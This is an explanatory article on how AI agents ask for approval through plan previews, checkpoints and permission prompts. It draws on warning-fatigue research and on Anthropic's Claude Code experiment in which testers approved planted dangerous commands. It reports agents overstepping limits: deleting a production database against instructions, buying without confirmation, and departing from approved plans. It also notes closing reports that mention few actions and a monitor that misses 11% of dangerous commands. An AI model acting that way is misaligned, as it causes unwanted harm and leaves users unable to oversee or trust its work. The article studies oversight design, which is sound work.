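# Plan previews, approval checkpoints and confirmation prompts in AI agent interfaces

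## What agents show and ask before they act

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools to run commands, edit files, click through websites, send messages or buy things. These actions change something outside the conversation, so most agent products show the user some of the planned actions and wait for approval. A plan preview is a list of intended steps shown before the agent starts to act. An approval checkpoint is a point in the task where the agent stops until the user approves, rejects or changes what comes next. A confirmation prompt is a request to approve one specific action, such as a purchase or a deletion. Coding tools usually call it a permission prompt.

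Agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody wanted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two incidents from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A request for approval guards against such actions only if the user reads it and can tell a bad request from a good one, and the agent then does what the request described.

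### The agent loop

All these designs interrupt the same cycle, which engineers call the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model either gives a final answer, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

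In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests the test command, and the output shows three failures. It then requests the contents of two files, an edit to one of them, and another test run. All three tests pass, and the model writes a one-sentence summary. The edit depended on files the model had not read when the task began, so any edit proposed in a plan at the start would have been a guess.

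Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and executes the calls. A tool call is only text until the harness executes it, so the harness can hold the call and ask a person to approve it. Claude Code checks each call against the user's settings, which let some tools run without a prompt and block others. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore doesn't necessarily end the task, and the user may soon get another request with the same aim.

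A person can enter this loop before the first action, before every action, or before selected actions.

### One task under three designs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove unused code from a repository, delete old branches, and make sure the tests still pass. No other file in the repository refers to the script `export.py`, but a scheduled job on another machine runs it every night. The developer knows about the job, but nothing in the repository mentions it.

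With a plan preview, the agent reads the files and then shows perhaps five steps: find unreferenced files, delete the six it has found, delete branches that developers merged more than three months ago, run the tests, and upload the result. The developer can accept, reject or edit the list. If it names the six files, the developer can spot `export.py` and remove it, but if the step just reads "delete unused files", the developer has to think to ask which ones. After approval, the agent in the pure form of this design finishes the work without asking anything else.

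When an agent asks for approval of every step, the developer sees one request at a time instead of a list. The first is to look into a folder, the next is to search for a function name, and then there is another search. The deletion of `export.py` might be the twenty-third request. That request is exact, because it shows the command that will run. But it follows twenty-two harmless ones, and the developer can't tell how many remain.

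An agent that asks for confirmation only before consequential actions can read, search and run tests without asking. It stops perhaps three times: before it deletes files, before it deletes branches and before it uploads anything. These requests deserve the developer's attention more than prompts for routine steps would. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and the size of an action is a poor guide. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, while one shell command may have direct authority over files, networks and running processes. Even "deletion" is too broad a category, because version control can restore a deleted file if someone had saved it there, while a branch that existed in only one place may be lost permanently.

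Commercial products mix the designs. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by its permission settings, and they found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings for that browser and opened Gmail there without asking. Michael and Roesner say agents tend towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts with real control or few prompts with little control and little information about who or what is deciding.

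### Foreseeing what an agent will do

The developer in the example needs what human-factors research calls situation awareness. Mica Endsley defined the term in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies that definition to people who work with AI systems. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the clean-up, perceiving means noticing `export.py` in the request, and comprehending means recognising it as the script behind the nightly job. Projecting means realising that tonight's job will fail, and perhaps also that the agent will then find and delete a library that only the script used. When the system is an agent, projection amounts to anticipation, the user's ability to foresee what the agent will do next and with what effect.

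Most software is easy to predict because the same button does the same thing each time. Agents are less predictable, and Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. A model usually picks its words partly at random, and its tools return different results at different times. Even with the randomness off and the same history, arithmetic rounding and differences between machines can lead to a different action. A different action early on then changes what follows, because its result goes into the next prompt.

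*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much an agent's actions vary when it repeats the same task. Four models each answered the same 200 questions ten times, and each question required facts from several documents. Ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. These agents had only three tools, for searching, retrieving a text and submitting an answer, so an agent that can run any command could vary far more.

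In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that the sequence of tools an agent used varied less between runs than the arguments, meaning the names, dates, search terms and message texts that the model passes to a tool. The study covered six models, each run ten times on 19 office-type tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Argument similarity fell to 0.52 for deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings. "Clean up this repository" is similarly vague, so a user might predict fairly well that the agent will search, delete and test, but much less well what it will delete.

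Yagubyan also found that variation in the choice of tools predicted failure, while variation in their arguments did not. That is reassuring for a search query, where two phrasings work equally well, but less so for a deletion, where the argument is the name of the file. Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments and may well be more consistent, though Rabanser and colleagues found across 15 models that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They separate outcome consistency (whether the agent succeeds or fails alike each time) from trajectory consistency (whether it takes similar steps). For a task with success rate *p*, they score outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², so ten successes in ten runs give 1, nine give 0.64 and five give 0. Ten failures also give 1, so a high score does not indicate whether the agent is right. An agent can also reach the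 same result through different steps, which matters to a person whose job is to approve those steps.

Plan previews are useful because an agent's behavior is hard to predict. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences in advance, because agents are meant to be flexible. Watching an agent do a task once is therefore weak evidence of how it will do it next time. A preview shows the sequence the agent intends for this run, which leaves the user less to predict. The National Academies say a transparent system should offer predictability, which includes both planned actions and predicted consequences. The five-step list in the example gives the actions but leaves the developer to work out the consequences. Developers do seem to act on previews. The participants in *Human oversight of agentic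 systems in practice* (2026) revised plans with the agent before it started, to steer it away from problems they foresaw.

### What the asking costs

The agent stops until the user answers its request, and answering interrupts whatever else the user is doing. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) observes that oversight tools generally assume users have the time and motivation for careful inspection, but people who work with agents sit through short waits of unpredictable length.

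Reviewing an agent's decisions also takes effort. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a conscientious approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task, guard against unintended results, keep track of the overall plan, and remember what the agent has already done. A preview gathers this work in one place but doesn't eliminate it. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported agent failures, caught unnecessary parts in a plan, including a new email service when one already existed, but spent a long time on the review because the agent kept proposing them.

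People also pay less attention to a message that keeps appearing without consequence. This effect, called habituation, was familiar from browser warnings long before agents existed. Approval fatigue is the corresponding decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests. Michael and Roesner warn that users overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should. Adding prompts can therefore make the existing ones less effective. Requiring approval for every step is the most vulnerable to this problem because it buries the few requests that matter among dozens that do not.

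### Three ways a review can fail

A user may approve a prompt without reading it, which is called rubber-stamping. After approving twenty-two searches, the developer approves the deletion of `export.py` with the same keystroke. A clearer description of the deletion would not help, because the developer does not read it.

A user may read a request carefully and still be unable to judge it. If the developer were replaced by a new colleague who had never heard of the nightly job, the colleague could understand every word of an accurate request and still miss the danger, because the fact that makes the deletion harmful is not on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related case, in which an experienced programmer relies too heavily on an agent when working in an unfamiliar language. More reading time helps little in such cases. Either the user needs different information or someone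 else should review the request.

Finally, a user may judge a plan correctly and the agent may still do something else. The developer strikes out `export.py` and accepts the rest, but an hour later the agent deletes the script anyway. This can happen because, unless the harness enforces it, an accepted plan is only text in the prompt, and at each step of the loop the model chooses an action based on everything the prompt then contains. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent. They call the plan "only *advisory*" and suggest that its influence may shrink as error messages and file contents accumulate in the prompt. Their agents skipped phases, reordered them and added others. Those plans came from the agent's built-in instructions, so the study does not show what happens to a plan that a user has just approved. User complaints suggest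 that agents depart from approved plans too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 763 failure reports (11.5%) concerned an agent that left the expected course, a category that includes departures from plans agreed with the user. Only 35 reports concerned the opposite fault, failing to adapt when circumstances changed. These figures are shares of reported failures, not failure rates for agent tasks in general.

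The user may not notice a departure from the plan afterwards either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven.

The designs are prone to these failures to different degrees. Step-by-step approval largely ensures that what runs is what the user approved, but the repeated prompts make the user more likely to stop reading them. A preview needs the user's attention only once, while they are still attentive, but it relies on the agent following the plan. Confirmation before selected actions handles both problems fairly well if the right actions are selected, but it provides no protection for the actions left out.

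### Measuring the reviewer

Three rates describe how a person handles a stream of requests. The approval rate is the share of all requests, harmless and harmful, that the user approves. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the user blocks. The false-rejection rate is the share of harmless requests that the user blocks. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and four imaginary reviewers:

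| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects 2% at random | 98% | 2% on average | 2% on average |
| Blocks 8 harmful and 12 harmless requests | 98% | 80% | 1.2% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one approves requests at random and the other catches most of the harmful ones. When harmful requests are rare, a good reviewer approves nearly everything, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. If *h* is the harmful share of requests, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, the approval rate equals 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*. With *h* at 1%, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Neither the catch rate nor the false-rejection rate is enough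 on its own, because a reviewer can perfect the first by refusing everything and the second by approving everything.

Product logs give the approval rate directly. Measuring the catch rate and the false-rejection rate requires knowing which requests were harmful, so researchers usually plant harmful requests in an experiment, where people may be more or less alert than at work. Even together, these two rates omit the time people spend reviewing, and they count a lost database and a lost temporary file as one miss each. They also fit plans badly. A developer who strikes one file from a list of six has neither approved nor rejected the plan, and if the agent deletes that file anyway, all three rates still show no mistake by the reviewer.

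## Browser warnings and phone permissions before AI agents

Browsers and phones had dialogs for approving risky actions long before people used AI agents. Some appeared only when the software detected a possible danger, such as a website on a list of known malicious sites. Others appeared routinely, whenever someone installed an app or accepted a licence. Most users heeded the danger warnings and skipped the routine screens. This matters for agents because most of their prompts are routine.

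### Android's permission screens

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, with labels such as "Read SMS or MMS" and "Full Internet access". Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others use their own phones in a coffee shop, without revealing that they were security researchers. They asked each person in the coffee shop to install a coupon app and, after the permission screen, asked what it had shown. Of the 24 people they counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the list existed, and ten did not know it existed. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

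The survey also tested whether people understood the permissions, asking each respondent three multiple-choice questions. Only 8 of 302 respondents got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. One serious mistake concerned the permission to place phone calls, which Android displayed under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card (32%) as thought it let the app make calls (35%). Even respondents who said they looked at permissions averaged only 30% on the questions, against 19% for the rest.

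In the coffee shop, only nine of the 25 correctly said whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages, which is no better than guessing. One of those who got it wrong had written some Android software. To know that an app can't do something, a user has to know which permission is missing from the list, and Android had 134 permissions.

Ten people knew about the permissions list but ignored it, and three of them said they used to look at it. About 90% of apps displayed a list, so seeing one gave users very little help in deciding which apps to avoid. Five of the 25 people could describe an installation they had cancelled because of permissions, although two of the five could explain few or none of the permissions on their own phones. Six people had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggest that a few experts who read the permissions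 might protect everyone else by writing about them in reviews.

Licence agreements may have taught people to accept dialogs without reading them. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording, and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary, made people less likely to consent, contrary to earlier findings in social psychology. Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that politeness wins a little extra consent but reduces automatic acceptance by more. The users had chosen to install a privacy tool, so one might have expected them to read more carefully than most.

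### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Mainly because of laboratory studies, many security researchers believed that users ignore warnings whatever the warnings look like. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against Firefox and Chrome usage data on 25.4 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

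| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings came from a Google list with so few false alarms that Akhawe and Felt treat them as negligible. The click-through rate for these warnings is therefore close to the unsafe approval rate, which puts Firefox users' catch rate for malware at about 93%. SSL warnings are harder to interpret because they can appear when someone is intercepting the connection or when a harmless site has set up its certificate badly. Some of the Chrome users who clicked through may well have judged the site correctly.

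Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings more often than Firefox users, by 37 percentage points. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks caused this gap, although Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. Chrome's malware warning required more clicks than Firefox's (two instead of one), yet users clicked through it more often. Also, 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on the SSL warning made the third, which suggests that they had already decided to continue. The appearance of the warnings probably mattered more, since Firefox's had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Chrome also blocked access to some sensitive sites with bad certificates, so its figures leave out cases in which users might have turned back. This omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

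Another part of the gap may arise because Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten). Approval rates for coding agents have the same complication. An allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt, removes requests that the user would have approved anyway, so the approval rate falls even though the user is no more careful.

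Chrome users also seem to have been more likely to click through SSL warnings they saw often. The most common SSL error, an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. People also dismissed the common error faster. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of fatigue, though an expired certificate may be more surprising on a site that used to work. In Firefox, which showed the type of error only in a second dialog, the type made little difference to what people did. Chrome users rarely looked for details, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings.

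Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt assume to be more technically skilled than average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. The pattern did not hold for every warning, but it is a reason not to assume that developers will review a coding agent's actions carefully. Laboratory studies had generally found much higher click-through rates than the field data, between 55% and 100% for SSL warnings in one study. In another, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Experiments that deliberately show volunteers harmful requests from an agent may have the same bias.

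Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, using visual cues to favour the safe choice. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of users who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points, and after its general release the share rose from 37% to 62%. The old design had therefore partly caused the careless clicking. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the layout of cookie banners and found that users shifted strongly towards whichever options needed no extra clicks. In the browser data, extra clicks had seemed to deter hardly anyone. Perhaps this is because a person facing a browser warning has already decided to reach a site, while few people care enough about cookies to open another menu.

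### How repetition wears attention down

Browser logs can suggest habituation but cannot isolate it, because common warnings differ from rare ones in other ways. Experiments can avoid this problem by repeating the same warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and declined further after that. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

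Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, extended this to a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four variations, which added a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Brain activity and eye movements declined within each session and over the week, and attention recovered only partly overnight. The varied warnings held attention better. However, participants made no real decisions, and they saw 260 images a day, far more than anyone sees in ordinary browsing.

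Their second experiment measured behaviour. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a screen listed the app's permissions. The instructions ruled out any app that could charge a credit card, delete photos, record audio at any time or sell browsing data. All the students had passed a quiz on this rule, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many forbidden apps. The share of forbidden apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55% when the screen always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% when its appearance kept changing.

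The decline occurred even though these students saw fewer than five permission screens a day. They still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, and about the harmless ones at 2.0. Some of the decline may reflect boredom with the task rather than with the screen, but both groups had the same task, so the 21-point difference at the end is good evidence that the screen's appearance had an effect. It is unknown whether that effect would last beyond three weeks.

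Vance and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the decisions, which gives a rate of decline per warning. If *p* is the probability of rejecting a forbidden app and *n* is the number of warnings a student has already seen, then, leaving aside the recovery after a day's rest, the model is roughly

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant − 0.027*n*

for the fixed screen, with 0.012 in place of 0.027 for the varied one. Each warning therefore cut the odds of rejection by about 2.7% or 1.2%. That sounds negligible, but the average student saw 71 warnings. Starting from 87%, the model's rates imply a catch rate of about 50% after 71 fixed warnings and 74% after 71 varied ones, close to what the researchers observed.

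Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box reported their score and they had to click "continue". Some participants saw a security warning after the first picture, others only after fourteen of these boxes. Those who had clicked through the boxes paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less often, especially if it looked like the score box. To test whether tiredness explained the result, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning, and concluded that it did not. Three later experiments, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), confirmed that people can become habituated to warnings they have never seen before. The effect was smaller when the warning looked distinct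 or required a different response. In the repository clean-up, that is an argument against letting the developer approve a deletion with the same box and keystroke as a search.

### What is different with agents

Agents prompt users far more often than browsers do. In Akhawe and Felt's data, the Chrome installations that displayed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four each in about five weeks. If an agent asks for approval of every step, three clean-ups with two dozen requests each would produce as many prompts as the students saw in three weeks. The overnight recovery would hardly have time to help. Attention may not decline at the same rate per prompt, but researchers have since measured a fall in catch rate within a single coding session.

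Harmful requests are probably also much rarer with agents than in the app-store experiment, where more than a third of the screens listed a forbidden permission and students had a regular reason to keep looking. A browser shows a malware warning because something looks wrong, whereas an agent often asks for approval simply because it is about to run a command. In this respect agent prompts resemble Android's permission lists, which most people skipped, more than the Firefox warnings that most people heeded.

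The agent also composes each action on the spot. Google could rewrite one SSL warning and test it on a huge number of people, but the exact command in an agent's request may never have appeared before. Nobody has reviewed it, so the expert minority that might have protected other Android users can't help. The app-store experiment suggests that new content doesn't keep people alert. The listed permissions changed from app to app in both groups, yet attention still fell fastest when the screen around them stayed the same.

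Finally, an agent's action may be harmful because of an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is unremarkable, and nothing in the prompt shows that the transfer breaks the original instruction. A complete log would include the copying step, but the user would have to find it and connect it to the attachment.

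## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the test with 1,053 people

Anthropic has published figures on how people answer the permission prompts in Claude Code. In 2026 it also reported an experiment on how people respond when one of these prompts contains a dangerous command. Nearly nine in ten approved the command, though it is less clear why.

### The prompt and its answers

In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as `rm` to delete a file. Reading and searching mostly need no approval, so the developer in the clean-up example would see no prompts for most of the twenty-two searches, but would still see them for edits, test runs and deletions.

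Anthropic gives an example of the prompt shown before an agent runs a project's tests. It has the title "Bash command" (Bash is the program that runs the commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer no, yes, or "Yes, and don't ask again". A plain yes runs the command once, while the third option also saves an allow rule for every command that begins with `npm test`. Some prompts also let the user approve the command and switch to auto mode, in which a separate model, instead of the user, reviews actions.

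According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, "don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits but is permanent within the project for shell commands. When the agent chains several commands together, one keystroke can save up to five permanent rules, one for each part that needed approval.

Users can also attach a comment to their answer. If they refuse, the model receives the comment as the reason and keeps working, whereas a refusal without a comment usually stops the agent until the user types something else. If they approve, the model receives the comment only after the command has run.

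Users can avoid most permission prompts by writing broader allow rules in a settings file, or by starting Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips nearly all of them. Anthropic advises using that mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It later did the same on the remaining plans, so many people who start using Claude Code today will rarely see the prompt. The figures below predate this change.

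### How often users say yes

In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had a rule that let almost any action through. About 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers an interpreter rule essentially the same as allowing everything.

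Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That number is harder to interpret because it combines users who sensibly exempted `npm test` with users who never see a prompt. 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which is the clearest sign that people want to be rid of the prompts.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

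If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of all requests. Users approved 97%, so they refused about 30 in every 1,000, and under that assumption at least 29 of those were harmless. People might refuse a harmless command because it runs the wrong tests or installs a package they don't want. The refusal rate may therefore mostly reflect how often the agent proposes something unhelpful. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject, but a plan gives users much more to disagree with than a command like `npm test`.

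The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. People may have become less careful, the agent's proposals may have improved, or the two figures may cover different users. Wider use of allow rules should have lowered the rate, as remembered exceptions did in Firefox.

Nobody knows what share of real requests is dangerous, and the figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The usage data therefore can't show how often users catch dangerous commands. Measuring that requires a test with planted dangerous commands.

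### The planted command

Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

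The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
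| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two points either way. The table also shows roughly how much these testers would have added as a second check behind auto mode. Together the two would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, where a second check was most needed. Some commands probably had less obvious warning signs, which made them harder for both people and auto mode to catch.

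The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. If the whole drop happened over 50 prompts, each prompt cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%, the same rate as for the unchanging screen in the three-week app-store experiment. The match may be a coincidence, since Anthropic doesn't define "early" and some testers had seen well over 50 prompts.

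However, the students in the app-store experiment began by rejecting 87% of forbidden apps, while these testers began by refusing only 17% of dangerous commands. Fatigue during the session might explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command when they had seen few prompts, unless prompts in their everyday work had already worn them out.

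### How far the result carries

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Modest bias could hardly produce a gap of 75 percentage points, so this is no reason to dismiss the result. But the announcement omits details that an outside reader would want to check, including the list of commands and the instructions to the testers. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. He also points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

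The article also gives no false-rejection rate from the experiment for the testers or auto mode, so the catch rates alone don't show which reviewer was better. If the testers refused ordinary commands about as often as real users do (3% of the time), their early catch rate of 17% reflects some ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but their 5% rate after 50 prompts is barely better than refusing at random.

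The testers also had nothing of their own to lose if a command wiped somebody else's practice folder. People in laboratory studies of browser warnings gave much the same reason for clicking through. Developers would presumably look harder at a command aimed at their own files. They would also know which of those files matter, unlike a stranger to the project. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate.

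A separate experiment suggests that low stakes are not the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 approved or denied each of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Nothing real was at risk here either, yet the group blocked 59.6% of the seven, while refusing only about 6% of the actions the tasks required. One of the seven was a low-risk phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the group allowed. Without that action, they blocked 68%.

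Yan's participants had an easier job in several ways. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. The session was short, and participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. They had first answered questions about spending, deletion and private data, which may have made them more alert. Seven in 18 actions were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a whole session.

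Early and late prompts are also hard to compare because Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. The people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest or had tasks that needed more commands, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Testers may also have checked less for a rational reason rather than from fatigue, since fifty harmless requests in a row are evidence that the agent is safe. The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so most testers must have seen the dangerous command before their fiftieth prompt, and the 5% figure comes from at most about 300 people.

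### Fatigue, rarity or inability

People can also miss things because those things are rare, even if they are rested and know what to look for. Researchers have studied this in airport baggage screening. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They become less willing to report a target, which also reduces false alarms, and they look at fewer objects in each image before moving on.

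The effect is stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing it, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. These included having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one worked, which was to mix in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it increased false alarms. Approving a command is a different task from searching an X-ray image, but the experiments on approval fit the same pattern:

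| Experiment | Share of bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| App store, unchanging screen | More than a third | 87%, falling to 55% |
| Simulated day, every action approved by hand | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Claude Code testers | One planted per session | 17%, falling to 5% |

The table doesn't prove that rarity was the cause, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. For example, the app-store students knew exactly which permissions to reject.

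A tester may also have read the command without understanding it. A shell command that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous can look harmless to someone who doesn't know what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of file damage by agents, found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reader can't tell from the command what it will do.

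The simplest change to Anthropic's experiment that would help separate these explanations is to show the dangerous command at a random point in the session, including as the first prompt for some testers. Those testers would not yet be tired of the session's prompts, so a low catch rate among them would point to something other than fatigue within the session.

The experimenters could also warn a random half of the testers that some commands will be dangerous. Participants in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of phishing emails, knew that their task was to tell phishing from genuine email, and they still misclassified about one in four. If warned testers caught most of the dangerous commands, the others presumably could have judged them too but weren't looking. If warned testers still approved most of them, more attention would not help. Experimenters could then show each tester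 the command again, ask what it would have done, and record how long the tester had originally looked at it. Someone who approves a dangerous command within half a second can't have considered it, while someone who studies it for twenty seconds before approving it has probably misunderstood it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced failures step by step in this way, though for finished code rather than permission prompts. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced defects that the supplied tests missed. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such cases. They relied on the supplied tests alone in only six cases, so few of the failures came from neglecting to check. In 23 cases their extra checks were too general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed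 the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

Skill mattered too, although the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. After the programmers had seen how their earlier solutions turned out, results improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, rather than declining with fatigue. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem worth as much effort, and Anthropic's testers may well have felt the same.

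Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint that recent failure keeps people alert, which would fit the research on rare targets. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people.

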